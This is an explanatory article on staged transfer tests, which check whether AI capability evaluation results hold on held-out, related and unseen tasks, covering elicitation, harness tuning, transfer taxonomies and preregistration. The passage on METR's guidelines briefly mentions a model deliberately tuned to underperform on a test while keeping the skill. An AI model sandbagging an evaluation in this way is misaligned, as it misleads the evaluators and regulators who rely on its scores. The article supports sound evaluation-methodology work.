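# Staged transfer tests: checking whether AI capability evaluations hold on new tasks

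## What a staged transfer test is and what it can test

A capability evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as repair faulty software, answer graduate-level chemistry questions or book a flight. Evaluators score the system on a set of tasks and draw a conclusion that nearly always covers more than those tasks. If a test contains a hundred software faults, for example, a company or regulator mainly wants to know how the system will do on faults that are not in the test.

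A staged transfer test checks whether an AI capability evaluation holds on new tasks. Evaluators tune the evaluation on one set of tasks, freeze it, and then run it on held-out tasks of the same kind, then on related tasks, and finally on tasks of a kind that nobody tuned for. The name is descriptive, not an established term. Researchers use much the same design, usually with fewer stages, under names such as held-out evaluation, cross-benchmark transfer and transfer testing.

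Both safety commitments and regulation can depend on this step. In a call for research proposals, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy pointed to "if-then commitments", in which AI developers promise a specific action, such as pausing training, once a system reaches a given level of capability. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Such thresholds offer no protection if the scores behind them hold only for the tasks in the test.

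### Tasks, systems and elicitation

A task is a single problem or scenario. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks for repeated use. Open Philanthropy uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process around them, including the test conditions, the grading and how evaluators report results. Two teams can therefore run different evaluations on the same benchmark and get different results.

The same model can also get different scores, because a score depends on the setup as well as the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, say that evaluators must specify, among other things, the settings, auxiliary tools and computing budget of whatever they are testing. "System" here means the model together with its prompts, tools, agent software and computing budget. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by running commands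 and reading the output. Engineers call the software around the model a harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, define it as the prompts, tools, memory, checking routines and control logic through which a model receives a task and acts on it.

The harness can change a model's score a lot or very little. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzles whose rules the player must discover, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra in two fixed harnesses. It scored 4.6 out of 100 in one and 21.1 in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 in its vendor's harness and 43.3 in the games harness. A statement such as "the model scores 21 on these games" is therefore incomplete without naming the rest of the system.

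A task family is a group of tasks made in the same way and requiring much the same skills. *Socratic Skill Learning* (2026) describes 35 families with 408 cases in total, between 5 and 17 in each. For each family, experts working with AI agents set a fixed goal and stated which features could vary, then built cases within those limits. One case per family serves as the example to learn from, and the others are candidates for held-out testing.

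Models often fail a task for reasons that have little to do with ability. An agent may refuse a harmless request or submit an answer without checking it, even with plenty of budget left. A bug in the agent software may also cut off half the instructions. Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools or training so that a model shows what it can do. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives three reasons for elicitation in its example guidelines. Someone who steals a model, or receives it openly, can adjust it further. Users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts that the evaluators never thought of. And an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has tweaked the model to fail the test while keeping the underlying skill.

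Evaluators elicit the system's capabilities on a development set of tasks, which they also use to tune the scoring and the evaluation itself. In the example protocol from METR (2024), they first elicit on the development tasks, then run the system on separate test tasks, score each run, and combine the scores.

METR's guidelines also sort failures by how easily elicitation can fix them. "Spurious" failures have a fix that works nearly everywhere, such as correcting the bug that cuts off the instructions. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs", which bear directly on transfer, have an easy fix for the tasks at hand that may do harm on others. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully will do well on short tasks but run out of budget on long ones. An evaluator who fixes a tradeoff on the development set raises the score there without knowing how the fix affects other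 tasks. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using the method.

### Why a score on tuned tasks is weak evidence about others

Scores on development tasks can be too high partly because of luck. Suppose evaluators write 50 equally good prompts, each of which gives the system a 60% chance of solving each task, independently of the other tasks. On 100 development tasks, the 50 scores will scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The best of 50 such scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so evaluators who keep the best-scoring prompt will report roughly 71%. On new tasks the same prompt will average 60%, because the extra 11 points came from selecting the highest score by chance, without any cheating.

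Automatic tuning makes this worse because a program can try far more variants than a person can. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) states that an optimiser with a large search budget and a fixed set of tasks can find changes that raise the measured score but leave performance on other tasks unchanged or worse.

The other part is knowledge of the particular tasks, which can enter the system through its software as well as through the model's training. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) examined STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best baseline agent from WebArena's developers. STeP's developers had written policies for the specific tasks in the benchmark. To reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address. This design suited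 the developers' aim of handling tasks they knew in advance, but the policy breaks if the site changes its addresses. The paper predicts that STeP's accuracy would be drastically lower on websites it had not encountered, but reports no run that tests this.

Machine learning has long had a standard defence against both problems. Developers fit a model on training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and measure the chosen version on test data that they used for neither step. A development set serves as both training and validation data, and contains everything that anyone looked at while tuning.

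The older scheme normally takes test data from the same pool as the training data. This is good enough for a model with one job, such as sorting spam from other mail, but an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language will get tasks that nobody listed beforehand. *AI Agents That Matter* therefore proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. A benchmark for one fixed kind of problem needs only new examples, while a benchmark for one task under changing conditions needs examples from changed conditions. A benchmark for a whole domain, such as web browsing, should hold back entire tasks, and a benchmark for fully general agents should hold back entire domains. Five of the 17 agent benchmarks in the paper's survey had or planned a suitable held-out set, including only one of the eight that covered a whole domain.

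### The four sets

A staged transfer test applies this principle in stages, so evaluators can see how far a result generalizes, not just whether it holds under one change.

The development set comes first. Evaluators may look at its tasks as often as they like, rewrite prompts, fix the scoring and discard broken tasks. They then freeze the prompts, tools, computing budget and scoring rules. Changing any of these afterwards would turn a later stage into more development data.

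The same-family stage uses new tasks from the same families as the development set. It corresponds to the test data in the older scheme and mainly detects scores raised by luck or memorised details. If the 71% score falls to 60% here, the winning prompt was probably no better than the others. METR's guidelines treat a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign that evaluators may have fitted the elicitation to the development tasks.

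The related stage comes next and uses tasks from other families that share skills or materials with the development set. Evaluators state what is shared before they see the scores, because almost any two tasks have something in common, and naming the shared skill afterward can make any result seem expected.

The last stage, the unseen stage, uses tasks from families that played no part in tuning or, as far as anyone can show, in training. Ruling out a role in training is hard for a model trained on much of the public internet. How to judge the distance between tasks is a separate subject.

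The stage gap is the difference in a system's score between two stages. A test with four sets gives several gaps, each of which corresponds to a different loss of similarity.

### Three questions about the same stages

The claim that an evaluation "transfers" or "fails to transfer" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different comparison to support it.

A staged transfer test can test whether a system's ability carries over to new tasks. Evaluators compare the system's performance on the development set with its performance on later stages. This is the most obvious reading of the test, in which the system is what is being tested.

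A staged transfer test can test whether elicitation carries over, meaning how much of the gain from tuning a system remains on new tasks. Evaluators run at least two versions of the system, one tuned and one in its starting state, on both the old and the new tasks. They then compare the tuned version's gain on the new tasks with its gain on the old ones.

A staged transfer test can also check whether the evaluators' conclusions hold on new tasks. They might conclude that one system is better than another, that a certain weakness causes most failures, or that the score on a new kind of task will lie in a certain range. They state the conclusion before the later stage and then compare it with the result. Carro and colleagues' framework allows for this case, since they note that the thing under evaluation can itself be an evaluation method.

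An invented example shows that an ability can fail to carry over to new tasks even when the evaluators' forecast holds. Evaluators ask a system 100 questions about short contracts, and it answers 80% correctly. They notice that nearly all the failures occur where the answer depends on two clauses far apart in the document. They write down a forecast that the system will score between 25% and 35% on sixty-page leases, where most answers depend on distant clauses. It scores 31%, so the ability has not carried over, but the forecast was correct. If the system had scored 78% on the leases, the ability would have carried over and the forecast would have been wrong. That outcome is arguably worse for a safety decision, because the evaluators would have reported a weakness that did not exist.

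In real data, ability and elicitation do not always vary together. *HarnessCompass* (2026) froze a harness that an automatic procedure had tuned with GPT-5.4, then ran both it and a bare starting harness with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Starting harness | Tuned harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used for tuning | 68.0% | 76.0% | 8.0 points |
| Held-out tasks | 70.2% | 73.6% | 3.4 points |

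Someone who looks only at the tuned system sees a fall from 76.0% to 73.6% and may conclude that nearly everything transferred. For the ability that is a fair first reading. But the starting harness did slightly better on the held-out tasks than on the tuning tasks, and the gain from tuning shrank by more than half. The elicitation carried over in part. (The model changed as well, so these figures cannot show how much would have survived with GPT-5.4.)

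Other results on elicitation are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks in a command-line environment, into 45 tasks for tuning a harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average on the final test was 63.2% both before and after tuning. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one did not change. Wang and colleagues see a strong tendency to overfit. They may be right, but a single task in a set of 34 is worth about three points, and the same procedure had raised the average by only 2.1 points when tuning and testing used the same tasks. The experiment could easily have missed a small gain on new tasks, though it more or less rules out a large one.

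Tuning that improves performance on the original tasks can reduce it on tasks that differ more from them. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) moved harnesses from Terminal-Bench 2 to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, without further tuning. Two of the tuning methods scored below the untuned starting harness while using 11% to 29% more text. The paper's explanation is that every prompt now included advice distilled from the old tasks, which added text without helping. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* reports a similar pattern for GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts automatically, with strong gains in a first phase followed by weak or negative transfer to new tasks.

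Some elicitation gains do transfer. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a method whose gains hold on several benchmarks after tuning on only 300 recorded runs from outside the test distribution. The method keeps only guidance that proves useful across tasks. Whether gains carry over seems to depend a good deal on the elicitation method, so evaluators have to test transfer for the method they used.

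An evaluation can support one conclusion that carries over to a new test and another that does not quite, even at a same-family stage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives an older example from image recognition. Researchers re-made the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, which amounts to a same-family stage. On one version of the new set, the eleven leading models each lost between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. The old scores would therefore have been slightly too optimistic as forecasts of accuracy, but the old ranking would have been about as good a guide as before for choosing a model.

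### Construct validity and external validity

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of validity. Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures the ability it is meant to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test.

Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Another concludes that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Accuracy on textbook questions can be measured directly, so the first claim needs evidence that success on olympiad problems goes with success on textbook questions. "Mathematical reasoning" is a construct, an abstract quality that cannot be observed directly, so the second claim needs an argument that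 olympiad problems measure it and not something else, such as familiarity with olympiad problems. The same score may support the first claim but not the second. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

The choice of tasks affects both kinds of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats the items of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and gives an example of a skewed sample. An exam that forbids calculators will contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from it cannot predict how a model copes with larger numbers, where language models have struggled. In the paper's review of 445 benchmarks, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their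 results with a more realistic setting.

Writers differ on how to separate construct validity from external validity. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) uses external validity to mean how results generalise to real-world performance, and keeps construct validity separate. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) calls construct validity an external validity issue, because it concerns how well an experimental setting relates to the claim researchers base on it. Open Philanthropy's criteria for good construct validity include a match between scores and real-world performance, which others would count as external validity. The definitions above keep the two separate, which makes a staged test easier to interpret.

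Whether a system that scores 72% on the development set would do as well on other tasks is mainly a question of external validity. A lower score on new tasks does not necessarily count against construct validity, because the system may have a real but narrow skill. It does count against construct validity if the score drops when only the names of files and variables have changed, because skill at repairing software should not depend on those names.

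With elicitation, external validity concerns whether the gain, rather than the score, carries over to new tasks. Construct validity depends on what the gain consisted of. STeP's fixed web addresses raised its score on a web-browsing test but did not make it better at navigating an unfamiliar site. Such tuning makes the score a worse measure of the intended ability.

The evaluation's conclusions are inferences in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, and a later stage tests their external validity directly. Success at that stage does not establish construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues note that if olympiad scores reliably predicted scores in college linear algebra, people could use them to make that prediction even while disagreeing about what "mathematical reasoning" is. A correct forecast for the unseen stage gives much more reason to trust similar forecasts than to believe that the evaluators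 have named the right ability.

### An example: System A

In an invented example, used again later, an agent called System A repairs software faults. Its evaluators have 100 tasks in each of the four sets. They tune the prompts, tools and scoring on the development set alone, then freeze them. A task counts as solved if the repaired program passes checks that the agent cannot see.

| Set | Tasks | System A's score |
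|---|---|---|
| Development set | Faults in Python libraries, each with a failing test that exposes the fault | 72% |
| Same-family stage | New faults from the same families | 66% |
| Related stage | Faults in Java programs, again with a failing test | 51% |
| Unseen stage | Faults that appear only when several programs run at once, with a user's complaint and no failing test | 33% |

The four sets may not be equally hard, so the drop from 72% to 33% does not by itself show that System A loses more than half of its ability on unfamiliar work, that its evaluators fitted it to the development tasks, or that their evaluation was misleading. These are three separate questions, and a single difference in scores cannot answer them all.

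## What makes a task related or unseen

Psychologists and machine-learning researchers usually say that learning task A transfers to task B if a learner who has practised A does better on B than a comparable learner who has not. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, in which a skill transfers if someone who is good at one thing is also good at another. A high score on B is not enough to show transfer in the stricter sense, because somebody also has to find out how the learner would have done without practising A.

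### Transfer in the strict sense

In 2005 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a Transfer Learning programme around this comparison. Adaptive systems then needed retraining for every new situation, and collecting the training data was the most expensive part of deploying them. *Effective Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2010) is the University of California, Berkeley's final report on a project that ran under the programme from 2005 to 2009, with a "Go/NoGo" test each year. It describes transfer learning as a process in which experience of task X improves the learning of task Y.

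*Evaluating Evaluations* (Gorski and Laird, 2009) describes the basic experiment, which has two conditions. In the control condition, a learner goes straight to the target problems. In the transfer condition, it works through a set of source problems first. Researchers then compare the two learning curves on the target problems. The learner that practised on the source problems may start higher, improve faster or finish higher, and it can have one of these advantages without the others.

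*Transfer Learning in Real-Time Strategy Games Using Hybrid CBR/RL* (2007) describes a program called CARL that learned to play a commercial war game in which the best possible score was 11. One version played a hundred games on the target map from scratch, and another practised on a source map first. When the target map had at least 1.5 times as many territories, troops and buildings, the practised version led by 2.6 points at the start and 0.9 at the end. When the target map had the same pieces but changed which side initially held each territory, the practised version led by 2.0 points at the start, but the lead was gone by the end. Most AI evaluations don't let a system learn over a hundred attempts, so they can only measure the lead at the start.

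The amount of transfer also depends on the formula. Write f_C(t) for performance at time t in the control condition, f_E(t) for performance in the transfer condition, and p for the best possible performance. Two of the measures that Gorski and Laird compare are:

- transfer ratio = ∫f_E(t)dt / ∫f_C(t)dt
- calibrated transfer ratio = 1 − ∫(p − f_E(t))dt / ∫(p − f_C(t))dt

The calibrated ratio is the share of the possible improvement that practice produced. Gorski and Laird tested both ratios on a simulated learner that had to cross a small grid to a goal, after practising with the goal one square from its final position. They expected practice to help slightly less on a 3×3 grid than on a 4×4 grid, because moving the goal by one square matters more on the smaller one. The calibrated ratio was lower on the 3×3 grid, at 0.79 compared with 0.83, but the plain ratio was higher, at 1.42 compared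 with 1.22. They consider the plain ratio unfit for comparing different tasks because features of the task itself, such as its reward structure, affect it. Anyone who claims that a skill transferred better to one task than to another therefore has to say how they measured transfer.

### DARPA's graded list

DARPA also graded pairs of tasks by how the target differed from the source. The list in the programme's 2005 information pamphlet runs from level 0 (Memorization) to level 10 (Differing), meant to be the most complex form of transfer. In *Graph-Based Analysis of Human Transfer Learning Using a Game Testbed*, Cook, Holder and Youngblood tested human volunteers on levels 1 to 8 with a video game about finding and defusing a bomb.

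| Level | How the target differs from the source | Example from the bomb game |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Memorization | It does not differ | Not used |
| 1. Parameterization | Sizes or positions change, but the same kind of solution works | A barrier that players can jump over is longer |
| 2. Extrapolating | Sizes or positions change enough to require a different kind of solution | An impassable barrier is longer, so players need another route |
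| 3. Restructuring | The same components appear in a different arrangement | A jumpable barrier and an impassable one swap places |
| 4. Extending | There are more components of the same kinds | Four layers of obstacles instead of two |
| 5. Restyling | The same components take a different form | Two buttons open a door instead of two keys |
| 6. Composing | The target combines components from two sources | The route comes from one game and the barriers from another |
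| 7. Abstracting | The solution keeps its structure but the details change | Players shoot open a wooden door instead of unlocking a steel one |
| 8. Generalizing | The same actions apply to different objects | Breakable trees surround the bomb instead of breakable boxes |

Cook and colleagues recorded 2,465 games and paired each volunteer who had practised on the source scenarios with one who had not. On average, the practised players learned faster and finished ahead at every level, although the difference in learning was statistically significant at only five of the eight. Their advantage also tended to increase up to level 6, whereas practice would be expected to help less at higher levels if the levels measured distance from the source scenarios. Cook and colleagues attribute the increase to the scenarios also becoming more complex, which made practice more valuable.

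The levels also mean different things in different fields. Klenk and Forbus (2007), in *Measuring the level of transfer learning by an AP Physics problem-solver*, applied six of them to questions in the style of a US high-school physics exam. There, "restructuring" means asking for a different quantity. "Extending" means adding distracting information, whereas in the war game it means adding troops and territory. Klenk and Forbus call all six levels near transfer. *Transfer Learning Through Analogy in Games* (2011) distinguishes near transfer, where the solution carries over almost word for word, from far transfer, where the two domains may look quite different and share only a deeper abstraction.

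Gorski and Laird (2007) also note, in *Investigating Transfer Learning in the Urban Combat Testbed*, that each level can describe either a change to the problem or a kind of reasoning the learner must be capable of. The designers of the bomb game used the first meaning, so a player may solve a level-7 problem without using abstraction. Cook and colleagues warn that their volunteers may have done this.

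### Why pretrained models rarely allow the comparison

At the lower levels, Cook and colleagues' practised players sometimes started behind the unpractised ones. Players were paired at random, so a newcomer who had practised was often paired with an experienced gamer who had not, but who had in effect been practising for years on other games.

Nearly every current AI model is like the gamer. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text and other data, then adapt it for particular uses. A strict test of whether learning A helped with B would need a second model with the same training except for everything relevant to A. Training a large model twice for one comparison is very expensive, and nobody has a reliable way to find and remove all the relevant material.

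Researchers in DARPA's programme had much more control. The designers of the bomb game decided what software agents received in advance and what they had to learn, such as the layout of the map and which obstacles they could jump. In a small forerunner of pretraining, a Stanford group in the Berkeley project had a program learn patterns from unlabelled news articles, then used those patterns to classify web pages and newsgroup posts. This improved accuracy by 10% to 30% on average. The experiment was small enough that the news articles were easy to leave out.

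Without a control, evaluators cannot tell whether a model scored well on a new task because it applied something it learned elsewhere or because it had already seen the task, or many like it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" any level of skill, which masks how well the system generalises. He observes that a person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that also serve other purposes, but that the same inference does not hold for a machine.

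Evaluators can still run the strict comparison for elicitation, as *HarnessCompass* did with its starting and tuned harnesses. That comparison shows whether elicitation transferred, but not where the model's underlying skill came from. A gain of zero is also hard to interpret. Tuning on Python faults may add nothing on Java faults because the model had already mastered both in pretraining.

### New to the system and new to its developer

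Chollet, who also created the ARC puzzles that led to ARC-AGI-3, sorts systems by how much novelty they can handle. The lowest level is no generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position belongs here, because it never faces uncertainty. Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples of known tasks, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs labels a new one. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019, Chollet considered living beings the only examples.

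The same-family stage mainly tests local generalisation. The later stages are meant to test broad generalisation, but whether they do depends on whom the tasks are new to. Chollet also distinguishes system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations the system itself has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

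The difference matters because developers can put their own knowledge into a system. With STeP's fixed web addresses, for example, even a model that had never seen WebArena could have reached the right page on its first attempt, but much of that success would have come from the developers who wrote the addresses. Measuring developer-aware generalisation means treating the developers as part of the system and counting what they have seen as well as what the model has seen.

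### Content, context and kinds of shift

DARPA's list and Chollet's levels don't cover in much detail the circumstances in which a learner uses a skill. Psychologists have disagreed for about a century over whether far transfer happens at all. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that much of the disagreement arises because researchers mean different things by "far". Their taxonomy separates what transfers (the content) from when and where it transfers (the context).

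Content has three dimensions. The first is the skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The second is the change in performance that researchers look for, such as speed, accuracy or choice of approach. The third is the demand on memory. A learner may only have to carry out a procedure on request, or may have to recall it unprompted and recognise that it fits. Context has six dimensions: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose (such as schoolwork or play), the social setting and the modality (such as a written or practical test). When a student learns a principle in a biology class and applies it months later to a family budget, the context changes on several of these dimensions.

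Most of the dimensions have an obvious counterpart for AI systems. A model may answer an exam question and then be given the same problem in a user's working files (purpose), in a screenshot instead of text (modality), or while working with other agents (social setting). The memory dimension is easy to overlook. In System A's unseen stage, for example, the agent no longer has a failing test to point to the fault. The repair might be similar, but the agent has to work out what kind of repair is needed.

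Hupkes and colleagues (2023) built the GenBench taxonomy for tests of language models, in *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (natural language processing). They classify each experiment along five axes:

- the motivation for the test, for example practical use or comparison with human learning
- the type of generalisation, such as to new combinations of known parts, new tasks, new languages or new domains
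- the type of shift in the data
- the source of the shift, for instance whether it occurs naturally or researchers generated it
- the locus of the shift, meaning the stages of training and testing between which it lies

The third axis comes from statistics. Let x be an input and y the correct output. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. In a label shift, as the taxonomy uses the term, p(y|x) changes, so the same input may require a different answer. In a full shift, both change. A moderation system faces a covariate shift when it moves from film reviews to political posts under the same rules, and a label shift when the posts stay the same but the rules change. A system that has learned the old rules well may do worse after a label shift than one that never learned them.

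Barnett and Ceci's scheme describes in more detail what the learner must do, while GenBench's describes in more detail where in a model's history the shift occurs. For a pretrained model, the shift may fall between pretraining and the test, or between later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and the test. Evaluators who borrow GenBench's taxonomy need to add the shift that matters for elicitation, which is between the tasks used to tune a harness and the tasks used to test it.

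### Unseen by whom?

A task can be new to one party and familiar to another, so "unseen" means little until evaluators say who has not seen it.

Whether a task is new to the model depends on the training data, and this is the hardest case to establish. Outsiders seldom have access to the data, and developers who search it for exact copies will miss translations and paraphrases. The model may also have trained on many tasks of the same family, even if the data contains no copy of the one being tested.

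Developers may know what kind of task a benchmark contains even if none of its tasks are in the training data. A company that knows a benchmark consists of software repairs, for example, may train its model on thousands of repair tasks it wrote itself. Klenk and Forbus's experiment is an intermediate case. The Educational Testing Service, which runs the physics exam, wrote the problems from templates that the developers could not see, and it administered the test itself. But it also gave the developers example problems, and the final quizzes contained variations of the same four types, so the developers knew the task families even though the individual items were new to them.

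Evaluators can establish most about what the elicitation team has seen, because they control the team's access. They can use access records to show that nobody who wrote prompts or chose tools opened the later stages. But a team that has read about the later tasks, or watched other systems fail on them, can still use that general knowledge to tune for them without opening a file.

Task writers can skew the new set if they know too much about the development set or the system. Writers who have just read a hundred development tasks will tend to write new ones that resemble them. If they test drafts on the system and keep the ones it fails, the set will make that system look weak, and a newer model may then appear to have improved only because nobody selected tasks against it. If they ask a model to draft the tasks, the problems may be in a style that the model handles unusually well.

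Whose prior exposure to the tasks matters most depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they want to measure the model's ability on new work, it matters whether the tasks were in the training data or the developer had seen them. If they want to know whether elicitation carries over to new tasks, it may be enough that the elicitation team has not seen the tasks, as long as the tuned and untuned versions use the same model. A forecast is a fair test only if the people who made it had not seen results from the later stage.

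System A's unseen stage shows how these answers can differ. Its evaluators can vouch for their own team, but they cannot say that the model has never encountered faults that appear only when several programs run at once, since textbooks and programming forums discuss them at length. They should say only that they found no sign of training on repair tasks of this form.

### Some hard cases

In an old puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wrong pair alone. If an evaluator rewrites it with three robots and a lift, almost all the wording changes but the solution steps stay the same, so a model that has memorised the original needs only to recognise it. Under DARPA's list, this change would count as restyling. The new version does not belong in an unseen stage, though it is useful for checking whether a score depends on wording.

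A smaller change to the wording can produce a newer task. Suppose the evaluator keeps the farmer, the river and every animal, but makes the boat large enough to carry everything at once. The memorised answer now takes more crossings than necessary. This is closer to DARPA's extrapolating level, where a change in size calls for a different kind of solution. If a model solves the original but fails this version, that would suggest it was recalling the answer.

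A task built from practised parts is harder to classify. Suppose System A has repaired faults in Python programs and, separately, in database queries, and now faces a fault that arises only from the way the two interact. Repairing it would mean combining practised skills in a new way, which GenBench would call compositional generalisation. If the evaluators can name the shared parts in advance, the task meets the definition of the related stage. But if parts of any size counted, almost any task would be related, because every programming task consists of practised commands and every essay consists of practised words. The evaluators therefore have to decide beforehand how large a part must be to count as shared, and use that threshold at every stage.

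The last case is a private task with a public twin, which can be unseen for testing elicitation but not for testing ability. An organisation writes a problem and keeps it secret, but a nearly identical problem appeared years earlier on a public forum that the model trained on. Secrecy prevents the organisation's own version from leaking, but the model may still remember the twin's solution, so solving the task is weak evidence of ability. The task may still be useful for testing elicitation. If the team tuned its harness without seeing either problem, a gain over the untuned harness is some evidence that the tuning carries over, unless the model already solves the task from memory with both harnesses.

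### Measuring the distance between tasks

Evaluators would find all this easier if they could put a number on the distance between tasks. There are several ways to try.

The easiest way to measure how related two tasks are is to count the surface features they share, such as vocabulary, file types, programming language or tools. A program can do this before any system has run, without anyone having to judge what the tasks require. But on the river puzzle, this method rates the version with robots and a lift as too different from the farmer version, and the version with a larger boat as too similar. Counting shared solution steps instead should work better. Cook and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Singley and Anderson, who found that the number of procedural steps two tasks share helps to predict how much transfers between them. However, this method requires assuming that everyone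 solves a task in the same way.

Another approach is to have people or models rate each task's demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs, as in the ADeLe system. Two tasks are then close if their ratings are close. This handles the robots and the lift correctly, because the new wording doesn't change the demands. However, the ratings describe a typical solver, and someone who has already heard the river puzzle needs only memory to solve it, not planning. Tasks with similar ratings may also have little in common. A chess problem and a contract dispute can both demand a lot of reasoning and expert knowledge, yet practice at one may not help with the other.

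The remaining option is to train a learner on A, measure how much it gains on B, and call the tasks close if the gain is large. This measures what evaluators ultimately care about, but a distance defined by transfer cannot also explain that transfer. Saying that little transferred because the tasks are far apart would be circular, and no result could contradict it. Researchers can avoid this only by estimating the distance from some learners or some pairs of tasks and using it to predict results for others.

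Even then, observed transfer is an odd measure of distance. Unlike ordinary distance, it can differ by direction. Someone who can drive a lorry can usually drive a car, but the reverse is much less certain. Transfer also depends on the learner, as the experienced gamers showed, and on how much room there is to improve. By this measure, the level-6 tasks in Cook and colleagues' experiment would generally count as closer to their sources than the level-1 tasks, even though a level-1 target is almost a copy of its source.

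Researchers have not agreed on a single scale for how related tasks are. More data alone would not settle the question, because tasks differ in several ways at once and nothing in the tasks determines how much each difference should count. Suppose the programs in System A's unseen stage are also in Python. In the table below, a 1 marks each feature that differs from the development set.

| Feature | Related stage | Unseen stage |
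|---|---|---|
| Programming language | 1 | 0 |
| Kind of fault | 0 | 1 |
| Information given at the start | 0 | 1 |

If every change counts equally, the related stage is at distance 1 and the unseen stage is at distance 2. If a change of language counts three times as much as either of the others, the distances become 3 and 2, so the related stage is farther away than the unseen one. Evaluators could choose the weights that best fit the observed transfer, but this makes the reasoning circular again unless they test the weights on new cases.

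If one stage includes every change in another stage and at least one more, it is further from the development set under any reasonable weighting of the changes. For example, Java faults without a failing test would be further away than Java faults with one. Neither of System A's related and unseen stages includes all of the other's changes, so nobody can tell from the tasks alone which is further away. The evaluators can still list the changes at each stage, and say for whom each one is new, before they look at any scores.

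## How to build the stages and keep them apart

Once evaluators have listed how their tasks differ, they can sort the tasks into stages. A later stage tests transfer only if nothing learned from it has shaped the system, the scoring or the forecast, so evaluators do most of the work before anyone runs the later tasks.

### The procedure

1. State the claim. Evaluators write down which system it concerns, which tasks it covers and what result would count against it. "System A is good at repairing software" rules nothing out. "System A will repair at least 40% of faults that users report without a failing test" does.
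2. List the ways in which tasks may vary. For System A these include the programming language, the kind of fault and the information given at the start.
3. Assign whole task families to stages. The development families supply both the development set and the same-family stage. Every other family goes entirely to one later stage.
4. Tune the prompts, tools and scoring on the development set alone.
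5. Freeze the system and the scoring, and record the exact model version, settings and code.
6. Record a prediction for each later stage, preferably as a range.
7. Run the stages in order, starting with the same-family stage.
8. Retire any set that has guided a change, since it is now development data.

Splitting all the tasks at random would be easier than assigning families, but it would put members of nearly every family on both sides of the split, so every later stage would be a same-family stage. Evaluators need a way to tell whether two tasks belong together. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a practical check for the benchmark's games, which is whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions take 200 lines each and one 180-line program solves both games, the games are probably too alike.

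Freezing is harder when the model runs on another company's servers. Providers may change a model's configuration in ways that total scores don't reveal, according to *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Rerunning a few development tasks alongside each later stage would help catch such changes.

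Recording predictions is a form of preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods and aims before they collect data. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, requires preregistration. The International Network's version of preregistration includes reviewing and approving draft reports of the results before work on the model begins. Evaluators who draft the report in advance have to decide what they would conclude from a score of, for example, 30% before they know their actual score.

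The order of the stages doesn't affect the scores if the system and the scoring stay frozen, but it matters when something goes wrong. If evaluators run the same-family stage first and find that the scoring program rejects correct answers, they can fix it before using any tasks from the related and unseen stages.

### Repairs after the freeze

METR's 2024 guidelines, an early worked protocol written mainly for evaluating autonomous agents, include rules for failures that appear after tuning has ended. The rules are based on METR's three categories of failure: spurious, real and tradeoff.

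| Failure | While tuning on development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, such as a crash in the agent software | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success |
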